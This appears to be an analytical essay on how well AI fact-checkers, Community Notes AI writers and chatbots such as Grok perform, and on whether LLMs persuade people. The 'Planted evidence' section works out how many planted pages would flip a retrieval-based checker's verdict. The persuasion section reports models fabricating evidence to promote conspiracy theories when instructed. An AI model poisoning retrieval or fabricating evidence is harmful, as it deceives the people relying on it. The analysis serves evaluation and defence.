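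SAFE's developers called its performance "superhuman". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a real fact-checker. His objection seems right. *VERISCORE* (2024) points out that SAFE's developers ran it on 38 topics but measured its accuracy only on biographies. Facts about a person's career are usually easy to look up. SAFE also discards claims that it labels irrelevant, and *VERISCORE* gives an example of an important claim that it discarded.

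### How much better are newer systems?

Recent results mostly use a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. In the editor's example, the machine had a precision of 30% and a recall of 80% for false articles, which gives an F1 of 0.43. For sound articles, its precision was 99% and its recall 90%, which gives 0.94. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.69, and counts each class equally however rare it is. The machine's accuracy, the share of articles it classifies correctly, is 89.5%. A machine that passed every article would have a higher accuracy, 95%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.49.

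*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models without web search had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering did slightly better on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, which puts it between about 0.6 and 0.8. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it, and almost never cited a page.

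The models scored highest when DeVerna and colleagues gave them summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, with GPT-4o reaching 0.90 and DeepSeek-V3 reaching 0.89. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited by their access to the right information and not by how they reason over it. The experiment only partly supports this, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the first six 98% of the time, so a model could do very well by recognising it and copying the rating. That would be useful against repeated claims, like the copies discussed in the last section, but it is little evidence of how well the models would check new claims.

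All 15 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so their scores without search are probably out of date. But newer models aren't better at everything. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that measures how often LLMs add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. A fact-checker that does this can find the right page and still misreport it. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did worse than its older Gemini 2.5 Pro (12.1% against 7.0%).

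*GauntletScore* matches the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a leaderboard that supplies both the claim and a document to compare it with. The leaderboard therefore tests whether a system can read evidence but doesn't test whether it can find any.

Better instructions can improve automated fact-checking. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen and He (2026) condensed the published guidelines of Agence France-Presse's fact-checkers into a guide for an agent to consult while it works. Their system, SkillCheck, scored 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points higher than the same kind of agent without the guide, depending on the LLM. The gains were modest but required no extra training, and they also appeared when the agent searched the open web.

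### Claims less than a day old

The most realistic test is of RealTiCheck, which Arya, Yenne and Kumar presented at the CCS security conference in November 2026 (*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*). RealTiCheck uses LLMs to search the web for news about a claim and to judge whether each piece of evidence supports it. It then combines these judgements into a verdict of supported or not supported.

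RealTiCheck had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks. Filtering the evidence improved its score, and filtering by relevance helped more than filtering by source. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only documents relevant to the claim improved it by 14.7%, and using both filters improved it by 19.1%. These appear to be relative gains, from 0.68 without filters to 0.72, 0.78 and 0.81 respectively.

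Arya and colleagues then compared RealTiCheck's verdicts with those of seven professional fact-checkers, whom they hired for six days. The professionals checked 174 claims less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. Claims this recent rarely have a published fact-check that a system could copy.

The results depend on how much of the evidence must support a claim before RealTiCheck labels it supported. With a threshold of 75%, its precision was 0.88, so about 12 in every 100 claims it labeled supported were not supported according to the professionals. A threshold this high also rejects more claims that really are supported. With a threshold of 25%, precision and recall were better balanced, and F1 for supported claims was 0.83. A simple majority often worked less well than a suitable threshold. The low threshold probably works because many early reports mention an event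 without confirming the claim, so only a few pages may clearly support even a true claim.

On claims where the professionals were unanimous, F1 for supported claims was 0.87. This suggests that some of RealTiCheck's apparent errors were on claims the professionals disagreed about, though unanimous claims are presumably also easier. With a sample of only 174 claims, a simple percentage near 83% would have a margin of error of almost six points either way, and F1 is likely to be at least as uncertain.

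The formula for the cost of catching a false article needs recall for false items, but RealTiCheck's 0.83 and 0.87 measure how well it identifies supported ones, so an editor couldn't use them directly. "Not supported" also covers claims that nobody has confirmed yet as well as false ones, so the label can give an editor a reason to wait but doesn't refute the claim.

### Why benchmark scores flatter the checker

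Published fact-checks often leak into the evidence. After the 2024 AVeriTeC contest, its organisers found that the documents they had supplied included journalists' fact-checks of some of the newer claims, and released a cleaned version. The original dataset had a smaller leak of the same kind. About 6% of the answers in its development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the claim first.

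The leak is much larger when a model can search freely. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with search gave a link to PolitiFact's article on the same claim in 46% of its answers, or 72% of the answers that contained any link. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023) found that fact-checking was much harder when the system was restricted in what it could retrieve. Finding PolitiFact's answer is useful to a reader checking an old rumour, but a score that depends on such answers doesn't show how well the system will do on claims that no journalist has checked yet.

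Most benchmarks also use claims that journalists have already selected, and members of the public ask about other things. *What do people want to fact-check?* collected nearly 2,500 statements on a wide range of topics from 457 people, who could submit whatever they liked to an AI fact-checker. A system that always answered "refuted" would be right on about 64% of the claims in AVeriTeC's test set. On the posts that social media users questioned, always answering "false" would be right only about half the time.

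AVeriTeC's annotators also removed some of the hardest cases. They discarded predictions, opinions, claims that depended on pictures or video, and claims they still disagreed on after a second attempt.

The weakest results are on claims that the evidence can't settle. The table shows scores from the 2024 contest by the annotators' verdict.

| Annotators' verdict | Share of test claims | Winner's score | Average score |
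|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 64% | 73% | 32% |
| Supported | 21% | 64% | 36% |
| Not enough evidence | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 5% | 19% | 6% |

The last two verdicts are so rare that ignoring them barely hurts a system's performance, and several teams did so. One team barred its system from using them because the LLM chose them too often. When people read the evidence that systems had found and judged it insufficient, the systems had labeled the claim "refuted" 60% of the time and correctly labeled it "not enough evidence" only 22% of the time.

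Outside a contest, a checker that treats missing evidence as refutation would do real harm, because it would call obscure true claims false when they may simply have no evidence online. The right label can also be unclear. FEVER's annotators had to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" because people can hold two nationalities, but many reasonable people would have chosen "refuted" because Wikipedia describes her as Colombian.

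People who fabricate claims have a strong incentive to choose ones that can't be proven true or false, like some in the articles Huang and colleagues generated. A benchmark that consists mostly of claims journalists have refuted will contain few of these.

### When people disagree

Measured accuracy is agreement with human labels, and people don't always agree with each other. To find out how often this happened, AVeriTeC's creators had a second group of annotators recheck 100 claims. They report a kappa of 0.619, where kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. The version they used is

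κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the share of claims that received the same label twice and k is the number of labels. With four labels, a kappa of 0.619 means that the two groups agreed on about 71% of claims.

Disagreement between annotators limits how well any checker can score. Suppose both groups of annotators are right equally often, make mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the three wrong labels. If each group gets a share a of the labels right, they agree at a rate of P = a² + (1 − a)²/3, so an agreement of 71% implies that a is about 84%. A perfect checker would then score 84% against either group's labels, and all its apparent errors would be the annotators' mistakes. AVeriTeC's final labels are probably more accurate than that because they went through further checks, but a system that scored 95% on them might well be learning the annotators' habits.

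These annotators worked for a data company and were not professional fact-checkers. Professionals look more consistent in their published verdicts. The 2023 comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact found only one conflict among the 749 claims both sites had checked, after allowing for small differences in their ratings. But both sites had chosen those claims and taken the time to settle them. RealTiCheck's professionals had to judge whatever claims had appeared in the past day, and they sometimes disagreed.

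Scores also depend on which labels a test uses. Two fact-checkers who rate the same claim "Half True" and "Mostly True" nearly agree, but a test with PolitiFact's six ratings would count a system as wrong if it chose one and the answer key had the other. F1 scores with six labels and with two are therefore not comparable, and GPT-4o's 0.90 doesn't show that it is a better checker than RealTiCheck.

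### Planted evidence

A fabricator can also mislead a checker by publishing false pages for search engines and chatbots to find. The headline scores above probably overstate how well the same systems would do against such an opponent, because the tests used the ordinary web or fixed collections of documents and didn't plant misleading pages. Techniques for writing such pages already exist. Two of the seven methods that Huang and colleagues used to generate false articles, MisinfoQA and PoisonedRAG, come from research on planting text for AI systems to retrieve. But VEX-Bench didn't test whether the articles could corrupt the checking of other claims.

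SAFE's mistake about *City of God* shows how little it might take to mislead an automated fact-checker, because unplanned repetition in the search results was enough to mislead SAFE.

A system that counts supporting pages is easy to attack in principle. Suppose a checker like RealTiCheck finds nine genuine pages about a claim, all correct. The table shows how many planted pages would reverse its verdict.

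| Share of evidence required for "supported" | Planted pages to make a false claim look supported | Planted pages to make a true claim look unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 28 |
| 75% | 27 | 4 |

Raising the threshold protects against false claims but makes it easier to discredit true ones. Writing the articles for any of these attacks would cost at most 41 cents, at VEX-Bench's average of 1.45 cents an article. Getting them into the search results would probably cost much more. If the checker reads only the top ten results, the fabricator needs three of them to get a false claim past the 25% threshold, or eight to get it past the 75% threshold, and writing more articles doesn't guarantee a place in the top ten.

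Restricting the checker to mainstream news would exclude most newly created sites, and the same restriction improved RealTiCheck's accuracy on ordinary evidence. Restricting it to relevant pages would not help much, because planted pages are written to be relevant. The news filter also has a drawback, since it would have kept the reports of Iceland's baby boom and excluded the birth records and the medical journal that refuted them.

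Another defence is to ignore pages that are newer than the claim, as AVeriTeC's annotators did to prevent leaks. This stops a fabricator from adding support after a claim starts to spread, but not from publishing the supporting pages first. The defence also depends on search engines dating pages correctly, and AVeriTeC reports that Google sometimes gets dates wrong.

A curated database like DeVerna and colleagues' collection of PolitiFact summaries is much harder to pollute, since a fabricator would have to get a false article past PolitiFact's editors. But it covers only claims PolitiFact has already checked, and DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge it would need continual updating and some way to handle conflicting evidence. Volunteers could update a database faster, but opening it to them would also make it easier to manipulate. *CoVer* (2026) lists coordinated manipulation of ratings among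 the weaknesses of Community Notes, the crowd-written fact-checks on the social network X.

A checker could also count sources instead of pages, so that ten articles repeating one report count once. This works well against plain copies, but an LLM can reword each article and attribute it to a different invented expert. The checker then has to trace every page to its original source, and at VEX-Bench's prices each extra search costs more than planting another page.

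## What changes when newsrooms and platforms use AI to check?

Fact-checking organisations mostly use AI to find claims worth checking and leave the verdict to people. Full Fact, which has used machine learning since 2016, licenses its software to other organisations. The software collects text from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media pages and splits it into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. A language model then labels each sentence by the type of claim it makes, such as a quantity, a cause or a prediction. Removing predictions and other uncheckable sentences leaves tens of thousands, which users can filter by topic. According to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, newer models also estimate how much harm a claim might do.

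The software also looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. The newsletter News Machines reports that the software compares 10 million pairs of sentences a day and finds only dozens of genuine matches. Because genuine matches are so rare, the software has to be extremely accurate to be useful. Suppose there are 50 genuine matches a day and it finds them all. If it wrongly matched one pair in 10,000, it would produce about 1,000 false matches, and fewer than 5% of its matches would be right. For half of its matches to be right, it could wrongly match only one pair in 200,000.

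Full Fact's staff explain in *How AI can help fact checkers* that they ask a generative model who is making a claim, or whether two claims mean the same thing, because the text itself contains the answer. They never ask it whether a claim is true, because they think no model can answer that reliably.

Journalists therefore still do most of the work of a check. In 2025 Full Fact published about 643 fact checks, or two or three per working day, and got 74 claims corrected or clarified. Matching probably helped most with the corrections. For example, the software showed how widely people had repeated a claim that the UK has the world's 12th largest "female health gap", and Full Fact then used a single check to get corrections from the House of Commons library, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and others.

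The time saved is harder to establish. In Full Fact's example, the software found the section of a two-hour podcast that contained vaccine misinformation. Full Fact reports that this saved "a lot of time" but doesn't say how much. A checker who would otherwise have listened to the whole podcast would have found the claim up to two hours sooner, but would still have needed just as long to check it. Meanwhile, AI has added to the work. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in the content behind four of the checks it published in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025. By October 2026, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?*, AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked.

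### Eighty-two photos overnight

Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, lets AI write the verdict as well as do the research. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes giving an agent 82 photos collected from X, some real and some fake, some accurately captioned and some not. The agent ran overnight and was finishing the next morning.

One image supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent traced it to an earlier post from 19 November, where it appeared beside a picture of the two supposedly recreating the outing in 2026. It found a March 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years, so they would have met around 2009. It also identified green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy, and found an announcement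 from the publisher that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops on 7 June 2005. It cited distorted lettering on the cases as a sign of AI generation. It concluded that the trip was fabricated and that the image's maker was unknown.

The Xbox date is the cleverest find, but on its own it would show only that the picture could not be from 2004. A real photo from 2005 with the wrong year in its caption would fail the same test. The interview is better evidence because it contradicts the claim that the two knew each other as children. Checking for a watermark would have been much quicker. The picture carried an invisible one from an AI image generator, but the agent could not read such watermarks. Caulfield checked a couple of other photos for them by hand, which he says took thirty seconds.

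Caulfield calls the results brilliant, "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". He judged the output himself, whereas RealTiCheck was compared with hired professionals, and he gives no error rate. Even if all 82 checks were right, a sample of that size could not rule out an error rate of 3 or 4%. Many of the photos were variations on images already debunked, sometimes ten years earlier, so the agent could build on old checks. Caulfield regards this as normal, since most human fact-checking also builds on earlier checks.

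Caulfield also says the checks require human validation. At five minutes each, validating 82 checks would take nearly seven hours, so one person would need about a full working day to validate what the AI produced unattended overnight. That would still save a lot of time if each check had otherwise taken hours. He expects fact-checkers to "continue to thrive as a profession", but predicts that by the middle of 2027 all of them will be supervising AI that works through claims in large batches.

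### Who can check cheaply?

How long it takes to check AI's work depends on what the checker already knows. Christoph Trattner, who directs a research centre on media technology at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations what it costs to have people do this checking. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

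None of the organisations had measured the time this takes, but *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) gives estimates from an editor at the regional daily Bergens Tidende. Reporters there write their own stories, and AI writes a short version of each.

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
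| Reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it as well | 1 to 2 minutes |

About one in ten short versions needs fixing, usually because the grammar is clumsy or a point is missing. The editor said hallucinations almost never occur, though a colleague at the paper's parent company told Trattner they are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally.

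Trattner's explanation is that checking takes little time for whoever did the original work, because the reporter already knows what the summary should contain. By contrast, in a survey he cites, American employees spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but was not. They often had to find out first what a right answer would look like. Trattner warns that the comparison is loose because these documents were longer. He also discloses that Bergens Tidende and its parent company help fund his centre.

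The explanation seems right, and it suggests that AI will help fact-checkers less than reporters. A reporter who checks a summary of her own story already knows the facts, like the demographer who has looked up Iceland's births. A fact-checker who receives a claim from a stranger is more like the office workers. An AI system that drafts a check with links to its evidence can give the fact-checker some of the reporter's advantage, but only if opening the links is enough to confirm the verdict. The Norwegian estimates therefore show that AI can save time on summaries, but they provide little evidence about claims from outside the newsroom. Better evidence may be slow to arrive, because *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026) found that researchers have paid little attention to how newsrooms should evaluate such tools.

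### AI writers on Community Notes

Social media companies have been moving the verdict from professionals to users. In 2025 Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced a version of Community Notes, a system that began on X, then called Twitter, in 2021. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, X fits a model to all the ratings at once, roughly of the form

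predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

In practice, negative viewpoint values correspond roughly to the political left and positive ones to the right. A note's helpfulness score stays low if only one side likes it, because the last term accounts for its ratings, but rises if both sides like it, because that term can't explain them. The model also pulls scores towards zero, so a note needs about ten ratings to have a chance of appearing.

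Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose Community Notes on X, though people still rate them. The most productive is X's own Community Writer, which its developers describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In four weeks of June 2026, it drafted a note about 240,000 times, counting repeat attempts on the same post. Its filters rejected five out of six drafts. It submitted about 40,000, and raters approved about 3,600, which made up 52% of all the notes that appeared on X. Among posts with an approved note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Approved notes per day have risen by 86% since AI writers were introduced, so they seem to have added coverage and not just displaced volunteers.

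Two independent studies have apparently conflicting results on whether AI writes better Community Notes than people do. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, a think tank, studied notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that 18.0% of AI notes were good enough to appear, compared with 8.9% of human notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and found that 13.1% of its notes were good enough to appear, compared with 18.0% of human notes.

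Neither comparison is entirely fair. AI writers could choose only from posts that users had already flagged, while people can write about anything, so the R Street Institute's figures partly reflect the AI writers' better targets. Li and Bakker avoided this problem by comparing notes on the same posts, but the human note usually came first and had more time to collect ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored higher, 0.21 against 0.18. This is probably the best evidence that raters prefer AI notes, though the difference is small.

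Rating the notes takes far more labour than AI saves by writing them. The R Street Institute found that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each note that appeared, while human writers needed 908. If each rating takes 1.5 minutes and volunteers' time is worth $15 an hour, as the institute assumes, each AI note that appears takes 7.6 hours of rating, worth $114. That is close to the $116 in wages for a professional check that takes four hours of work.

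The institute concludes that AI writers contributed professional fact-checking labour worth between $577,000 and $3.4 million over seven months. But these totals appear to count all 31,464 notes that AI wrote, and 82% of those never appeared. Counting only the 5,673 that did, the same method gives about $104,000 to $625,000, which is less than the institute's $646,500 estimate for the volunteers' time. The volunteers do supply agreement across political lines, which a lone professional can't. The volunteers' work per successful note has also fallen since then. In June 2026 the Community Writer, which deletes notes that start badly, used about a quarter as many ratings per successful note as all other writers combined.

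Rating also limits how quickly notes appear. An AI system can draft a note in minutes, but half the posts in the largest feed available to AI writers were more than three hours old when they arrived. Notes that were accepted or rejected then took a median of six hours to get that verdict, whether a person or an AI had written them. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. If 80% of reposts have already happened, a 46% cut in the rest prevents only about 9% of the total. A note that appeared after 40% of reposts would prevent about 28%.

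None of these studies measured whether AI notes are accurate, because raters judge helpfulness. Medical professionals found nearly all of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, but that study dates from 2024, before AI writers existed. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an inaccurate AI note. In October 2025 the news channel MSNBC posted a video of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston, and an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying the video was from 2017, though it was new. Raters never approved the note, so the system worked as intended, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated its claim in a post he later deleted.

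Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need one, a reason they gave in half of their "not helpful" ratings. In one case, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was only a joke. Raters still spend time on notes like this, which accurately check claims that nobody was making.

### Asking Grok

Users of X who don't want to wait for a note can ask Grok, the site's chatbot, whether a post is true, and usually get an answer within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand) counted over 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. But *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked, whereas an approved note appears to everyone who sees the post.

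Grok covers much more than Community Notes does. *Fact-check?* examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in early 2026, and only 3.3% carried a visible note. Part of this gap exists because X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate, though volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts.

Renault and colleagues also compared an older version, Grok-3, with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a given professional 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the professionals agreed with each other (59.3%). That is impressive for a free answer within seconds, but the professionals disagreed so much that the comparison can't show how often Grok was right.

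Grok's answers are also hard to check. Only 30.4% of those in the 2026 sample named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. For a reader who doubts an answer without a source, checking it takes as much work as checking the original post.

Chatbots seem to do worst on breaking news, when people most want a quick answer. During the first days of the Israel-Iran war in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport reached 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) cites Grok's check of the video as an example of incorrect fact-checking.

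In February 2026 Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about the claims it was checking, just before it published its own articles. In five months it identified 39 major errors. For example, most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of the broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated, and the claims fact-checkers select are probably harder than average.

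After Full Fact published its article about the Ryanair picture, every model that had got it wrong gave the correct answer. Other corrections went less well. Grok had produced a fake quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Once Full Fact's article was out, Grok's answer no longer included the quotation but said he was not the mayor.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. The first objection is fair, since two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation. The retest is weaker evidence, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company. By then the chatbot could probably find Full Fact's articles, so the retest doesn't show how it would have answered on the first day. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and pointed out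 that the questions contained links to posts rather than the pictures or videos themselves.

### What stays expensive

Some parts of a check don't get much cheaper with AI. Suppose one of the four hours in a professional check goes to phone calls and another to an editor's review. If AI did the other two hours of work for free, the check would still cost $58, half the original $116. A better model couldn't lower that cost unless it also replaced the calls or the review. The saving is larger for Caulfield's photos, because nearly all of the evidence was online, but it might be close to zero for a claim about what happened in a closed meeting.

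In *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) argue that AI is making some checks take more work. Reporters used to rely on documents, websites and voices on the phone. People can now fake all three, so a reporter may have to verify a source before using it to verify a claim. Real photographs are also hard to verify. In July 2026, detection tools caught a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support, but when his office released a real one a few days later, no tool could prove that it was genuine.

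Fact-checkers are divided about how much of their work AI and Community Notes can take over. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who welcomed the wider coverage these systems could bring but worried about bias, AI's weak grasp of context and how slowly notes appear. The study recommends using volunteers, AI and professionals together.

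Professional fact-checkers need someone to pay them, and their funding has been cut. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026), written by the editors of a journal issue on the subject, describes significant funding cuts since early 2025 and links a financial crisis in the United States to Meta's withdrawal. Outside the US, Full Fact's late-2026 fundraising appeal, *Fighting misinformation*, reports "significant income gaps" after big technology companies cut the organisation's funding.

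These cuts could also make the automated systems worse, because many of them rely on professional checks. Caulfield's agent reused old fact-checks, and several chatbots in Full Fact's trial got the right answer only by citing Full Fact's own articles. The sources AI writers cite most on Community Notes include Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP Fact Check. If no professional has the money to check a claim first, an AI system has to work from whatever else is online.

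## Do AI corrections persuade as well as AI falsehoods?

Persuasion is separate from verification, but a correct verdict does little good if nobody believes it. In experiments so far, LLMs have been about as good at talking people into false beliefs as out of them, except when the model refused to mislead or was told to stick to the truth.

### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, knowing it was an AI. In the treatment group, the model received each participant's reasons and argued against them. The control group talked to it about something unrelated.

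In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the treatment group, 27% of believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, belief had not significantly rebounded. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who rated the theory as extremely important to how they saw the world.

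The result surprised many psychologists, who thought conspiracy theories met emotional needs and so evidence would have little effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts had failed because believers often know far more details than the sceptics who argue with them. Biologists who debated Duane Gish had a similar problem. An LLM can answer each of a believer's points immediately and at almost no cost, and its answers here seem to have been accurate. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker evaluated a set of the LLM's claims and rated 99.2% of them as true and none as false.

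The published data had errors. Phelan's 2026 *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in *Science*, explains that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the code and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The average fall in belief is still about 20%, though the more detailed figures above come from the original version. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*), so the main finding looks sound.

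AI conversations can also reduce false beliefs about politics and recent events. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A conversation with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than simply telling them the claims were wrong did. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested conversations about the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump in 2024. Two months later, after a second attempt, people who had talked to the AI about the first were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the second.

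### Talking people into one

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM argued either for or against it. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

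| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

When GPT-4o had no special instructions about accuracy, its arguments for and against a conspiracy theory changed people's beliefs by statistically indistinguishable amounts. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard version argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations. People rated the arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. This may be partly because the model was agreeing with something they already found plausible.

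Corrections produced large shifts in belief more often than falsehoods did, which the averages don't show. The first version of GPT-4o moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. The falsehoods mostly persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it.

Corrections also worked. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, their confidence rose to 99%, and after a second conversation rebutted that evidence, it fell to 10%. Across the first study, the second conversation reduced belief by 19 points, leaving it about 6 points below where it had started. But the conditions were ideal for a correction, and a checker would rarely get any of them outside an experiment. The correction came immediately,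 it reached everyone who had heard the falsehood, and the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. In some conversations, it started by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by presenting selected true facts without context. This is hard to fact-check because each claim is accurate on its own.

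GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to mislead. It argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that favour the truth, but this protects people only from fabricators who use those models, and the other three companies' models complied at least 88% of the time.

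Corrections had their largest advantage over falsehoods when Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for it, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant. People may worry more about their reputation when they post than when they rate a belief in private. Participants did not publish their posts, but if people behave the same way on real platforms, corrections will spread further than the falsehoods they correct.

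### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The models that made false claims most often were not the most persuasive. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and raised belief by 16 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them 41% of the time and raised belief by 23 points. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a much larger experiment supports the same conclusion.

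Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs. They measured changes in opinion, such as support for a policy, so their results don't directly show how easily people come to believe something false. The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point.

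Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When GPT-4o's March 2025 version was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

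The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product, not an advantage for fabricators. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. An honest model should therefore persuade about as well if it can find enough true things to say. This is easy when correcting a famous conspiracy theory, because people have been collecting the counterevidence for years, but much harder when correcting a new rumour about a minister's health.

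The experiment does show how AI can automate the Gish gallop. Readers who tested AI-assisted tools in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* needed about four minutes per verdict, so checking 22 claims would take them about an hour and a half. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment lasted nine minutes on average. If the most persuasive ones were about that long, checking the chatbot's claims would take roughly ten times as long as the conversation itself.

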